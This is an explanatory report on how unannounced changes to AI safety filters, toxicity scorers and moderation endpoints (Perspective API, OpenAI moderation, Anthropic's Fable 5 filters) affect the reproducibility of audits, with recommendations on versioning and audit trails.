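# Unannounced changes to deployed AI safety filters and the reproducibility of audits

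## What a safety filter is, and what an audit of one needs

A safety filter is any component in or around an AI service that blocks, flags, rewrites or reroutes content for safety reasons. Most large chatbots use several. Some are small models that score text for violence or self-harm, some are written rules, and some are instructions the company places before the user's conversation. Companies adjust these filters often, usually without changing the product's name.

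This is a problem for anyone who tests such a service from outside. In an audit, someone tests a system against stated criteria and reports the result to others, such as a regulator or the public. If the company changes the filter a week later, the report describes a service that is no longer available, and outsiders may have no way of knowing. Investigators face the same problem when someone is harmed and they need to find out which rules applied that day.

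### One message through the service

In Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, an input classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories) scores a user's question before the chatbot's model starts to answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels, from safe to high. A classifier's output counts as a violation if the score is above a threshold, which Microsoft sets to "medium" by default.

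The provider can retrain this classifier, move the threshold or add a category without changing the model's name. It can also change how much text the classifier covers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that the checks extend to memory, files and web search results. Text the user did not type can therefore trigger a filter.

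The question is then combined with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the provider writes. The system prompt is ordinary text, so the provider can change it by editing it, without any training.

The next component is the model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. The provider can replace its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or change the settings under which it runs. Answers can also depend on who is asking, so two people who send identical words to the same named model can get different ones. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a refusal boundary that can become more conservative for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

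An output classifier checks the model's reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design in which a probe of the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together in the suspicious ones. Over a month of traffic, this system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, whereas the earlier classifiers had added 0.38 percent to the refusal rate. The provider can change the threshold at either stage, and changing the probe's threshold affects which exchanges reach the stronger classifier.

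Some classifiers take their rules as text. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, takes a written policy and the content to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company can update that policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

Finally, there may be a safety router, which sends flagged messages to a different model from the one the user chose. The destination model can change too. In June 2026, flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. By August, the destination for biology was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone who asked Fable 5 the same virology question in both months could have received answers from two different models, neither of them Fable 5. What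 happens to a flagged request also depends on how the user reaches the model. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the Claude apps switch models automatically by default, but on the API (the interface through which other software calls the model), a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback.

The safety configuration is the full set of settings behind a filtering decision: the model, classifier, thresholds, rules, system prompt and routing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also include retrieval, tools, serving software and hardware, because any of these may affect the behaviour being tested.

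### Names, versions and silent updates

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model or filter with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company updated its alias "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. Pinning means choosing a snapshot or configuration that will not change until the user changes it or the provider retires it. Providers normally announce a withdrawal (deprecation) before carrying it out (retirement).

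Anthropic states that since its 4.6 generation, a Claude model name without a date has denoted one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update, although many developers assume such a name is an alias. In August 2026, the company changed the biology filter on Fable 5 but kept the model's name. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in the company's tests the number of biology questions that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85 percent. The "configuration" that Anthropic says it does not update evidently excludes the classifiers around the model.

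A silent update, following *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), is a change that affects what users get and is not publicly tied to a named version and a date. Anthropic published a dated post about the Fable 5 change, so it was not silent in the ordinary sense. But the post gives no identifier for the old or new classifier, so an auditor who tested the service that week can cite a date but not a version.

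Developers report a model's evaluations and safeguards in a system card. The card is evidence about the service people use only if there is a chain of custody, a checkable link from the system the developer evaluated to the system it serves.

### Three reasons for a different result

An auditor who sends the same question twice may get a refusal one day and an answer the next. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a similar case from June 2026. The writer's question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model on a Wednesday but got a normal response soon afterwards. A filter change is a good guess, since Anthropic was working on its filters at the time, but one try on each day isn't enough to establish it.

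When a repeated test gives a different result, the cause may be random sampling rather than a changed filter. Language models choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can yield different replies, and an output classifier may pass one and block another. The tester can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero or fixing the random seed, but the provider can still change the system.

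The remaining possibility is that the test changed. The wording may differ by a few characters, the account may be new, or the auditor may be using the API where the original test used the app. The test also includes the auditor's scoring rules and how the auditor handles outages. When Microsoft's filter is down, the request goes through unfiltered with an error message attached, and a careless auditor would record that the filter missed the content.

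Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how much work it takes to tell these explanations apart. The study concerns bias rather than safety filters, but the problem is the same. Facchini asked a dated OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The study made 5,400 calls in September 2025 and 5,400 more a year later. The prompt files were identical to the byte, which rules out a changed prompt. The advantage the model gave founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero, and the advantage it gave elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In a third run five weeks later, the elite-university figure was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs looks too small to explain the drop.

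This is decent evidence that the system changed, though it has weak spots. A joint test of nine effects was significant (p = 0.005), but no single effect remained significant in the stricter analysis by founder name. A newer OpenAI model in the same study, gpt-5.6-sol, varied about as much within one run as between two runs five weeks apart. Facchini also could not say what had changed behind the model name. Safety filters are one candidate, along with default settings, infrastructure and the model itself.

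An auditor can't tell whether a filter has changed even from the most detailed information available from a provider, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to API responses to identify the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis tested these fingerprints by collecting 69,600 of them between March and May 2026, across six model names, with the prompt and all settings held fixed. The dated snapshot that Facchini audited returned 163 different fingerprints. Many of these may reflect only different servers. OpenAI has not published precisely what a new fingerprint means, so an auditor who sees one learns only that something differs.

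### An invented audit

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends a service 1,000 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones. The service's classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks anything above 0.5. After the auditor publishes, the provider raises the threshold to 0.7. The service now allows a message that scores 0.6, which it would have blocked during the audit.

| | Published audit | After the change |
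|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed, of 1,000 | 120 | 210 |
| Harmless messages blocked, of 1,000 | 30 | 8 |

Anyone who relies on the published audit now believes that the service lets through 12 percent of harmful messages and blocks 3 percent of harmless ones. The true figures are 21 percent and 0.8 percent. The audit therefore makes the filter look both safer and more annoying than it is, and a school and a hospital might each draw the wrong conclusion from it.

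The provider's decision to raise the threshold may have been reasonable. If one message in a thousand is harmful, then in a million messages the higher threshold lets through 90 more harmful ones and blocks about 22,000 fewer harmless ones. Many product teams would accept that tradeoff, depending on the harm in question. The change is a problem for the audit only because nobody recorded it.

Now a different auditor repeats the test and finds 210 misses. Chance is easy to exclude, because two fresh samples of a thousand messages would seldom differ by more than about 30 misses if the true rate were still 12 percent. But the original auditor may have made mistakes, the two auditors may have scored replies differently, or the service may have changed. Suppose the original auditor counted a message sent to a weaker model as "blocked" and the later one counted it as "answered". Misses would then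 go up and false blocks would go down with no change to the service. A higher threshold would produce the same pattern. Ristea and Mavroudis point out more generally that when a name does not identify exactly which system was tested, a failed replication cannot show whether the original claim was wrong, the method differed or the system changed.

Results for each message, which the published totals don't include, would make it much easier to tell a raised threshold from a retrained classifier. If the classifier is unchanged, raising the threshold can only release messages that were blocked before. All 120 of the original misses would therefore reappear among the 210, and the 8 blocked harmless messages would all come from the original 30. A retrained classifier would normally miss some harmful messages that the original caught and block some harmless ones that the original let through.

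### What the records must contain

An audit trail is the stored record of what a system did, when, and under which version and rules. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the trail should be chronological and tamper-evident, and that it should record human decisions, such as who approved a change, alongside technical events. Audit trails have three uses, which need somewhat different records.

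Repeating an audit requires the test messages, the verdict on each one, the scoring rules, the type of account and an identifier for every part of the safety configuration. Ideally, auditors can also replay a test, which means running an old input through the same configuration that first handled it. Replay requires the provider to keep the old configuration in working order, not just a record of its version number. Missing records are hard to recover later. Facchini had not stored the name of the model that the provider reported serving in 2025, and by the time it was needed, OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far. The collection code is therefore the only evidence of which model was originally used.

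**Reconstructing an incident** means establishing what a system did in a harmful event and why. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need to know which model version was live in that channel at that moment, which prompt template and filter rules were active, whether the customer was included in a partial rollout, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. A list of release dates is not enough. The conversation log must be linked to the log of configuration changes at the level of the individual user. Even a complete trail shows only the order of events, so people still have to work out the cause.

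**Proving compliance** requires records that a sceptical outsider can trust. A regulator who approved a system in March wants to know in September whether the company is still running it. The audit trail must tie approvals, exceptions and test results to specific versions, and it must be protected against later editing. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from there on. This exposes edits to existing entries, but it can't reveal a system change that the company never logged. A company that controls the entire log could also rebuild the chain from scratch unless an outside party holds a copy of the codes.

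### Why providers move quickly and say little

People try to get around filters, and once a working bypass circulates, every day of delay in fixing it helps attackers. Providers are also under pressure to fix filters that block too much, because users whose harmless questions keep getting blocked complain or leave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe launching with strict filters and adjusting them afterwards, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Other changes are routine maintenance or staged rollouts that nobody thinks to announce. Providers may also keep changes secret because a detailed notice of what a filter now catches would help attackers decide what to try next. Anthropic already charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An auditor who sends a thousand harmful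 messages may look much like such an attack, and could end up testing the stricter treatment reserved for suspicious accounts. It is harder to say how much secrecy the threat justifies, and the answer affects any proposal for fixed and recorded configurations. Changing a filter quickly does not always require secrecy, though. Anthropic publicly announced the August change to Fable 5 and explained in general terms what the new classifier would let through.

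## Perspective API: a toxicity scorer retrained without version numbers

Perspective API is a free web service that scores how toxic text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections, and will close it on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw has retrained the underlying models repeatedly, often without telling users. The effects of this retraining are unusually easy to measure because researchers kept many of the old texts and their scores.

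A website sends the service a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. The main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) explains that the number is a probability. A score of 0.9 means a reader would very likely find the comment toxic, but it doesn't measure how severe the comment is.

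Perspective supplies only part of a safety filter, since each website chooses its own threshold and decides what to do with comments that score above it. The Spanish newspaper El País warned commenters before they posted. The gaming platform FACEIT used the score to issue warnings and bans, according to Jigsaw (2021). When Jigsaw retrained the model, all of these filters could change even if no website had changed its settings. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners and almost two billion requests a day.

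Researchers also came to rely on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 evaluated it as a baseline model and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Any change in the scorer could affect the results of those 140 papers, though the review does not estimate how many reached a wrong conclusion.

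### How Jigsaw updated the models

Jigsaw numbered its models, at least for a while. Rieder and Skop found a release called TOXICITY@6, dated August 2018, and a statement from Jigsaw that it updated its models regularly. But the scores users received didn't include these numbers. Google's technical definition of the API, in a revision from March 2020, has no field for requesting a model version or reporting which version produced a score. Its label "v1alpha1" refers to the format of requests and replies. Hartmann and colleagues were still using "v1alpha1" in 2026, after years of model retraining.

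Perspective also had no changelog. Conversation AI, the research effort behind the API, offered an email list for news such as the addition or withdrawal of models. However, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Jigsaw said in that group that it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change unannounced.

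Some changes didn't involve retraining. After critics published examples of biased scores, Jigsaw changed its public demo so that text scoring below a certain threshold appeared as "not toxic". According to an April 2018 update to the ConceptNet blog's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), the model was fundamentally the same. Someone who tried the demo before and after might well have concluded that Jigsaw had fixed the model.

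### Scoring the same text again

Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore text that other researchers had already scored with it. This is a cleaner test than repeating questions to a chatbot because the text stays the same, so any difference must come from the scoring.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers test a language model by giving it the prompts and using Perspective to score the text it generates. The creators had scored the dataset before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023, counting anything above 0.5 as toxic.

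| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Roughly 10,000 prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while 232 moved from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49 percent in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table give 46 percent.

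Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. The preprint by Pozzobon and colleagues lists the prompts whose scores changed most. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A prompt containing an obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show that every change was an improvement, and the study did not compare the new scores with human judgments.

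The second test used HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that adds new models over time. In its toxicity test, each model writes five continuations for each prompt, and Perspective scores them. HELM scored each model around the time it was added and did not rescore it later, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. HELM's main measure, the share of continuations that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 had the largest shift, with its toxic share falling from 10.7 to 9.0 percent and its rank moving from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places because other models' scores changed, though its own stayed at 10.1 percent.

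The results for recently added models did not change, which suggests that Perspective gives stable scores between updates and that the differences elsewhere are not noise. The least toxic models also barely moved. Many of those came from Cohere, where the study's authors worked, but Cohere's models ranked near the top both before and after the rescoring. HELM's scores had gone out of date within about six months of its release.

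### How a method can appear to reduce toxicity

Researchers who develop a way to make language models less toxic usually compare it with earlier methods, but they often copy the earlier results from published papers instead of rescoring the old text. If Perspective has since begun giving the same text lower toxicity scores, the newer method gets an unfair advantage.

UDDIA, a method published in 2022, shows how large the advantage can be. Its "expected maximum toxicity" was originally 33.2 percent. This measure is the highest toxicity score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's text months after publication, the figure fell to 23.6 percent. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

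A team developing a new method in early 2023 might, by coincidence, produce exactly the same text as UDDIA. The team would get 23.6 percent if it scored this text with the current version of Perspective. If it then copied UDDIA's 33.2 percent from the earlier paper for comparison, it would report that its method reduces toxicity by 29 percent, even though the true reduction is zero.

UDDIA itself may have benefited from a change in Perspective, because the UDDIA paper took its comparison figures from a 2021 paper that had used an older version. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods at the same time, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others on this measure than it had when published, while another method, DAPT, looked less toxic. Since the update affected methods differently, researchers can't correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount.

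Rescoring only the continuations isn't enough either, because researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept using the 2020 labels to divide them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 prompts have the old label "toxic", but the new scorer rates only 54 of them toxic. A model writes something toxic after half of those 54 and after a tenth of the other 46. Its toxicity rate on "toxic prompts" is about 32 percent with the old labels and 50 percent with the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that measured toxicity rose when they rescored the prompts as well as the continuations, especially for toxic prompts. Harmless prompts labeled toxic, such as one about an IoT product, had been making models look safer than they were.

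Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers rescore all the text in a comparison and publish that text with the scoring date. If an earlier team did not release its text, its scores are not safe to compare with new ones. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a model is added. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model.

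### Does changing language justify silent updates?

The best defence of Jigsaw is that a frozen toxicity scorer gets worse over time. People invent new slurs and coded expressions, and old words change meaning. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, note that the web "develops its own lingo over time". Developers may also want to fix a scorer's mistakes. It would be hard to argue that newspapers should have kept using a model that scored mentions of arthropods as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues, who criticise Jigsaw for the silent retraining, accept that changing language warranted the updates.

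This is a good argument for retraining, but a version number would not have prevented any of it. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, had already used version numbers for retrained models in ORES, a service that scored edits to help people find vandalism. Each ORES score came with a model version. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes (August 19th, 2016)* (2016) announced a forthcoming retraining, explained how users could detect it, and advised them to discard stored scores whenever the version changed. For one example edit, version 0.1.1 gave a 29 percent probability that the edit was damaging, while version 0.1.2 gave 18 percent. ORES also supplied suggested thresholds that software could read automatically, so websites could adjust their filters after an update.

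The ORES change came from retraining on the same data, which shows that scores can shift even when language hasn't changed. Jigsaw may be right that emailing users about every small update is impractical, but software can automatically attach a version number to every score.

Withholding version numbers does little to protect the filter here either. Abusive commenters could learn from a version number that the model had changed, but not which insults it had learned to catch. They could already detect a change by resubmitting old comments and comparing the scores, as Pozzobon and colleagues did.

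Whether to keep old versions available is a harder question, because doing so costs money and some websites would probably stay on an outdated model out of inertia, leaving their readers with worse moderation. That could justify retiring old versions after a while, or offering them only to researchers. But a publisher moderating today's comments and a researcher comparing results across five years need different things from a scorer, and Jigsaw gave both the same unlabelled one. The defence justifies frequent updates, but not leaving users unable to tell which model produced a score.

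### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for such a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration. After the shutdown, researchers can no longer follow the advice to rescore old and new text together.

To preserve what they could of Perspective's scoring, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between 22 May and 28 August 2026, including RealToxicityPrompts, and obtained 5,897,618 scored texts. About 4 percent of the records failed, mostly because they were in languages that Perspective does not support. The archive contains the time of each request and six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and threat. The time stands in for a version number, which Perspective did not provide. If Jigsaw updated a model during those 14 weeks, a user of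 the archive would have to infer the update from the scores.

The archive preserves Perspective's scores for a large, fixed collection of texts in the summer of 2026. Researchers can use it to compare a new toxicity scorer with Perspective, or to see how scores for RealToxicityPrompts have changed since 2020. Because the archive cannot score new text, it doesn't support the main use of RealToxicityPrompts, which is scoring the continuations that each new language model generates. A model released in 2027 will have no Perspective score, so nobody will be able to place it properly in the old rankings. Someone could train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores, but nobody could check it against the original on new text.

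The archive can't restore earlier versions of Perspective either, so a researcher can't find out how the 2020 model would have scored a 2026 comment. For privacy and licensing reasons, the archive contains identifiers instead of texts, so users must get the texts from the original datasets. Some social media posts may already have disappeared.

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data, and its remaining score data. With working copies of the models, researchers could score new text and perhaps repeat old studies properly. Hartmann and colleagues believe a release at this stage would have very little downside for Jigsaw.

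### Requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance. The most relevant to silent updates is reproducibility, which would require maintainers to give every release a fixed version that researchers can cite, and researchers to record the model, dataset and metric behind each result. They point to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing tool, as proof that this is practical. Its contributors raise a task's version number whenever a change makes new results incomparable with earlier ones, and they record the date and a description of the change.

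Transparency means opening the model weights, training data and labelling instructions to outside auditors. Jigsaw published more than most companies, including model cards and its own bias tests, but left important gaps. For example, it did not document that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A version number would not have revealed this limit, so versioning and transparency solve somewhat different problems.

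**Independence** means that no single company controls the tool, and that the tool is separate from whatever it evaluates. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags a harmless expression, the filter removes it from the training data, and the model then gets a good grade for avoiding it. Under this requirement, the same tool could not be used both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it.

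Two other governance requirements are that independent audits run continuously, with fixes published, and that several institutions fund the service so that no single funder can end it. The remaining five concern bias and the meaning of toxicity: maintainers should define what they measure, consult affected communities, take context into account, reflect disagreement between human raters, and report performance for each language.

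According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier both fixes its versions and clearly defines what it measures. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint is an obvious substitute, but it uses an alias, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Researchers can download open-weight alternatives such as Llama Guard and keep a fixed copy, but these models take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so researchers need to track the prompt's version too.

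Publishing a filter's weights could also help people evade it, since they could privately test their wording as often as they liked. This is less of a problem if researchers use a separate filter from the ones that protect live websites. Jigsaw could have updated the live filter every week while researchers used a numbered release. Every year or two, researchers could have moved to a new release and scored the same texts with the old and new ones to measure the difference. This would need funding, but Hartmann and colleagues have not estimated the cost. They acknowledge that research grants usually run out well before this kind of infrastructure stops needing maintenance.

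## Moderation endpoints and cloud guardrails: what can be pinned, and for how long

A website that loses Perspective API at the end of 2026 can replace it with a filter from a large AI or cloud company. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint scores text and images. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer filters alongside the models they host. Some of these services let customers choose a version, which Perspective never did. However, the version may cover only the customer's own settings, and the provider can still withdraw it.

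### "Latest" and "stable"

OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) introduced the moderation endpoint to help developers protect their applications against misuse. A developer sends text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag. The developer can rely on the flag, whose thresholds OpenAI chooses, or apply their own thresholds to the scores.

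Developers could request the early classifier under two aliases. OpenAI upgraded "text-moderation-latest" automatically, and promised in its API reference to give advance notice of any change to "text-moderation-stable".

On 24 August 2023, OpenAI told developers that it would update the "latest" version of its moderation model the next day, according to a message a developer posted in the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*. OpenAI expected the update to perform better in every category and suggested that anyone who preferred a static version switch to "stable". Developers had time to change the name in their code, but hardly enough to find out how the new classifier would treat their own sites' comments. OpenAI said only that "stable" would not change "at this time", so developers who switched didn't know how long it would stay the same.

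The developer who posted the message had never specified a model and asked whether the update mattered. Another user replied that it shouldn't, because the calls would go to a new model. That answer is enough for someone who only wants working moderation, but it doesn't help someone who must later explain why the filter blocked a particular comment.

The distinction between the two names eventually became meaningless. In OpenAI's *text-moderation* listing, both point to the same snapshot, text-moderation-007.

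### Calls that named no model

On 26 September 2024, OpenAI released a new classifier under the alias "omni-moderation-latest". It can score images as well as text and has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, "illicit" and "illicit/violent". According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new classifier outperformed the old one in 98 percent of the languages tested.

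OpenAI's API reference now listed the new classifier as the default. A developer tested this by sending the same text with and without a model name, and posted the scores under the forum version of OpenAI's announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*. The call without a name returned the same scores as "text-moderation-stable", which were very different from the new classifier's.

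Another developer posted an example in *Choose the latest Moderation model*, using the test question "Which artist could help with a murder?" When the developer named no model, text-moderation-007 gave the question a violence score of 0.07 and did not flag it. When the developer asked for "omni-moderation-latest", the new classifier flagged it for violence and both illicit categories, with scores between 0.40 and 0.45.

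One question can't show which classifier is better, and this one could be an innocent riddle about Caravaggio. But a developer or auditor who trusted the documentation would have thought the new classifier was running when the old one was, and the auditor would have attributed the old classifier's misses to the new one.

Anyone who had stored the full response could have caught the error, because it contained the name text-moderation-007. The new classifier's response in the murder example contained only the alias, so a developer who stored it would have no record of which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's sample response at launch had a different name in that field, "omni-moderation-001", which is missing from its later list of snapshots.

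According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of the text classifiers on 28 April 2025 and shut them down on 27 October, "stable" on the same day as "latest". By then the old and new classifiers had overlapped for thirteen months, so any developer could have run a sample of their own text through both and adjusted their thresholds. Perspective's users had no such overlap. Since the shutdown, however, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to replay a text through text-moderation-007. The parties to a dispute over a comment it blocked in 2024 would have to rely on whatever scores the website kept.

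### Whether developers can pin the current classifier

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and shows that the alias "omni-moderation-latest" points to it. Developers can pin the classifier by putting the dated name in their requests. Hartmann and colleagues rejected the endpoint as a successor to Perspective partly because they mistakenly thought it had only an alias. They are right that the alias can change, and their other objection, that OpenAI's fixed list of categories doesn't clearly define what the tool measures, still applies.

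The listing also suggests that the model behind the alias hasn't changed since its launch. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published that June, supports this by describing the 2024 snapshot as the endpoint's model. There is some reason for caution, because *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked the endpoint and several chat models over the summer of 2025 and found both announced and unannounced changes in moderation. But that finding covers the systems as a group, so it isn't evidence that this snapshot changed.

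OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to continuously upgrade the endpoint's underlying model, and that rules based on scores may need recalibration. Presumably this applies to the alias and not to the dated snapshot, since OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version. OpenAI recommends the scores for audit trails, among other uses, but its sample code requests the alias, so a developer who copies the code will end up with an audit trail that doesn't identify the classifier.

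OpenAI's June 2026 document gives auditors useful test results for a snapshot they can call. For each category, it reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a number from 0 to 1 that summarises how well a classifier picks out harmful texts across all possible thresholds. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Because this measure covers every threshold, auditors can't use it to work out how many harmful messages get past the thresholds OpenAI uses for its flags.

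The tests also date from the snapshot's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets. A developer who pins this classifier gets consistent scores, but it may not recognize much of the slang of the past two years. Unlike Perspective's users, developers can at least decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

### How a pinned threshold can give a new result

In the 2024 forum comparison, the old classifier gave the test text a harassment score of 0.46, and the new one gave it 0.89. A website that blocks any comment scoring above 0.5 would have published the text under the old classifier and blocked it under the new one, even if its staff had recorded the threshold and never changed it.

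The new classifier lowered the same text's score for graphic violence from 0.46 to 0.18, so it was not stricter in every category. A site that blocked text scoring above 0.4 for graphic violence would have started to let it through.

OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by calibrating the new scores. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 70 percent of the texts scored at 0.7 violate the policy. At launch, OpenAI expected thresholds to work much the same on future models, since a given score would keep its meaning.

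Calibration helps, but it doesn't guarantee that two classifiers will lead to the same decisions. Suppose 50 of 100 comments violate a policy. A weak classifier can't tell them apart and scores them all at 0.5. A better one gives 0.9 to 50 comments, of which 45 are violations, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are violations. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a website with a blocking threshold of 0.6 would block none of the comments with the first classifier and half of them with the second. Most websites would welcome the change, but an audit done with the first classifier wouldn't describe what the website blocks with the second.

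A record also needs the rule that turned scores into a decision. The new classifier's highest score for the murder question was 0.45, and OpenAI flagged the question, so OpenAI's threshold for that category must be lower than 0.45. A website that ignored the flag and used its own threshold of 0.5 would have allowed the question under both classifiers.

### How long a pinned version lasts

A pinned version is useful only while the provider keeps it running. Facchini used public documents from October 2026 to compare what five model developers and one host promise about retirement. One person classified the 43 passages with help from a language model, so some of the finer distinctions are debatable, but the notice periods are easier to check. The table combines Facchini's findings with information from the companies' own pages.

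| Service | Minimum notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude 3 Haiku: 60 days |
| Google | None stated for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; otherwise 1 month | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
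| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date only |
| Amazon Bedrock (host) | 6 months for most models; 45 days for some | Claude 3 Haiku: 6 months in most regions |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their policies called for. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but Facchini found no stated reason for the three months' notice it gave for GPT-4.1. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the provider can edit.

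OpenAI edited its policy in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, the three-month minimum notice applied to specialised variants, such as models for coding. By November, OpenAI had extended it to image generation models, and on 10 November it gave users of gpt-image-2 three months' notice. Users of two earlier image models had received six. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke a promise, but a customer who had planned on six months would have been wrong.

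Anthropic's notice periods have also become shorter, though they remain within its policy. In 2025, it gave users of Claude 3 Opus and several older models about six months' notice. Since December 2025, it has announced every retirement 60 to 62 days ahead, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. That is enough time to move an application to a new model, but a researcher who repeats a test every six months could miss the whole notice period.

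Anthropic does more than the others to preserve old models. It has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again some day. It also concedes that retiring models cuts researchers off from ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI may let some customers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but few outside auditors could afford it.

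Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't cover the filters around the model, so the preserved weights would let someone repeat a test of the model but not replay a filtering decision. Anthropic tells developers that when a previously stable model behaves oddly, the most likely cause is a change to this surrounding infrastructure, which includes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic.

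Anthropic's 60 days' notice applies when it withdraws a model, not when it changes a filter around one. Facchini cites the case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. OpenAI gave six months' notice for its text classifiers because it offered them as separate models that customers could request by name. The filters inside a chat service don't usually have such names, so a deprecation page has nothing to list.

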